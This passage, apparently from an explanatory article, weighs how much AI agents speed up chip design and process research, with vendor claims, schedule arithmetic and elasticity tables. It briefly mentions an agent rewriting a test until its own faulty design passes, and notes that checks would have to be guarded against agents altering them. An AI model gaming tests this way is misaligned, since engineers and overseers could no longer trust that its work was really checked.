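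Investors expect much more. Huxiu reports that Ricursive Intelligence, a startup founded by the AlphaChip team, reached a $4 billion valuation. Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence* describes the company's goal as "designless" chips, meaning customers would choose the trade-offs they want and receive a design ready to manufacture. The valuation reflects investors' hopes, and Sequoia's description includes no results.

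### Agents inside chip companies

Chip companies buy much of their design software from Cadence and Synopsys, which both promoted AI agents in 2026. Cadence put its ChipStack agent into early deployment at Nvidia, Qualcomm, Altera and Tenstorrent. Altera reported that checking took about a tenth of the effort "in some areas".

In March 2026, Synopsys estimated that writing and testing the circuit code for a large chip takes a team four to six months. Its agents were doubling customers' productivity, with gains of up to fivefold in selected cases. In July, Synopsys demonstrated an agent that could produce checked circuit code up to 50 times faster than traditional methods without its agents, but it didn't define that baseline further, and customers were still evaluating the product. Synopsys named AMD among the companies testing its autonomous tools. In early evaluations, finding and fixing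 errors took 25 to 40 percent less time, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys advances agentic AI chip design with AMD and Microsoft*. Smaller companies sell similar systems. Cognichip's customers include the chip makers Renesas and SiTime.

The smaller gains are probably the better guide to everyday work, since "up to" figures describe the best case. Wang warns against comparing or multiplying these speed-ups, because each company chooses its own task, baseline and standard for a finished result. Agents can also produce changes faster than engineers and checking software can assess them. In the worst case, an agent rewrites a test until its own faulty design passes.

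### What halving one stage achieves

Suppose a new chip takes three years from first plans to finished product, and writing and checking the circuit code takes one of those years. If AI halves that stage, the project takes 30 months instead of 36, so a company can develop chips 1.2 times as fast.

| Speed-up of the design stage | Length of that stage | Length of the project | Speed of development |
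|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 36 months | 1 |
| 2 times | 6 months | 30 months | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 25.2 months | 1.43 |
| 50 times | 1 week | 24.2 months | 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 24 months | 1.5 |

A 50-fold speed-up would save little more time than a tenfold one, because the other 24 months of work would still remain. To shorten the project further, AI would have to speed up architecture, layout, manufacturing or testing too. Krishna and colleagues expect that agents covering the whole design process could cut the time to tape-out for the most complex chips from 18–36 months to 3–6 months.

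Rushing can also cause delays. If an error slips through and the company has to manufacture the chip again, it might lose all six months it saved by halving the stage. If faster work made such an error 25 percentage points more likely, the average saving would fall from 6 months to 4.5.

A company could also keep its three-year schedule and use AI to try many more designs. Its chips would then improve more per generation. The calculation above leaves out that benefit, which could be larger than the benefit of finishing sooner if engineers now settle for the first design that works.

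### Why process research is harder to automate

An AI agent improves a design by trying a change, looking at the result and trying again. If a simulation takes four hours, the agent can complete more than 2,000 rounds in a year, each building on the last. An experiment that keeps wafers in part of a fab for two weeks allows 26 rounds a year, and one that needs finished wafers allows about three. A larger budget allows more experiments at the same time, but the agent often needs the result of one experiment before it can plan the next.

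AI can eliminate some of the waiting by improving simulations. Light blurs the tiny patterns on a lithography mask, so engineers already do heavy calculations to work out how to distort the mask so that the printed pattern comes out right. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a lithography startup, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster. Synopsys reports that Nvidia's graphics processors speed up some simulations of new chip materials as much as 50-fold. That gain comes more from faster hardware than from AI doing research, but it is a small example of chips helping to improve chips.

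A simulation can help engineers choose an experiment, but they still have to check the prediction on wafers. The simulation includes only the effects that someone thought to model, and a manufacturing process can fail because of a slightly worn part or an impurity nobody knew about.

AI also lacks some of the knowledge that chipmaking requires. Krishna and colleagues suspect that their agent misread circuit code because language models learn from so much ordinary software. Public text contains even less about the settings of a particular etching machine or why a batch of wafers failed than about circuit code. Manufacturers keep most of this information secret, and some of it is unwritten and known only to experienced technicians. TSMC could train an AI on its own records, so secrecy is a bigger problem for newcomers than for the market leader, but unwritten knowledge is a problem for both.

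In a working fab, software already moves wafers between machines and adjusts settings based on measurements. Machine learning can extend this by predicting which machine will soon drift out of tolerance or identifying which step caused a fault. This would help most when a manufacturing process is new and many chips are still faulty.

### Whether AI does a fifth of the research

On one estimate, AI would need to do 20 percent of hardware research for the chip-technology loop to accelerate by itself. Whether the industry is close to 20 percent depends on how one measures AI's share. The next table describes an imaginary chip industry.

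| Research work | Share of all hours | Tasks in which people use AI | Hours that AI saves | Tasks that AI does alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Circuit code and checking | 40% | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| Layout | 15% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Process and equipment research | 35% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Whole industry | 100% | 77% | 18% | 3.5% |

AI assists with three quarters of this industry's research tasks, saves almost a fifth of the hours, and has fully automated less than a twentieth of the tasks. The first figure is high because a task counts even if AI saves only one minute of it. The second includes time saved on tasks that AI only partly does. The third is the lowest because people still check most of the results.

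Synopsys's figures allow a rough guess at how much research time AI agents could save in the real industry. Suppose that chip design makes up half of hardware research, and that writing and checking circuit code makes up half of design work. If agents doubled productivity in writing and checking code at every company, they would save 12.5 percent of hardware research hours. With the fivefold gain that Synopsys reports for selected cases, they would save 20 percent. Many companies were still only evaluating agents in 2026, so the actual saving was probably well below 12.5 percent, even if agents also helped somewhat with layout and simulation.

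The share of chip design and manufacturing that AI can do could rise quickly, as AI's share of Anthropic's research did in 2026. Verkor's agent went from designing a small processor to doing tasks 80 times larger within months.

Even an accurate count of hours saved would not show whether the loop can accelerate. The 20 percent threshold is an elasticity, so whether it is met depends on how much additional AI would further speed up research.

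A chip company could measure this with a randomised experiment like the one Cunningham and colleagues suggest for software research. It would give some projects ten or a hundred times as much AI as others, with the same engineers and test equipment. It could then use Wang's proposed measure, the time until a change passes every required check. The company would have to set those checks in advance and prevent the agents from altering them. The table shows how much faster research would become.

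| Elasticity | With 10 times as much AI | With 100 times as much AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.05 times | 1.10 times |
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | 1.58 times |
| 0.2 | 1.58 times | 2.51 times |

The company would also have to test chips made from some of the designs, to make sure the faster projects had not simply let more errors through.

The experiment would need to be repeated in process research, where one trial could take a year. Suppose the elasticity were 0.3 in design, well above the threshold of 0.2, but only 0.02 in process and equipment research. If each made up half of hardware research, the combined elasticity would be 0.16, below the threshold.
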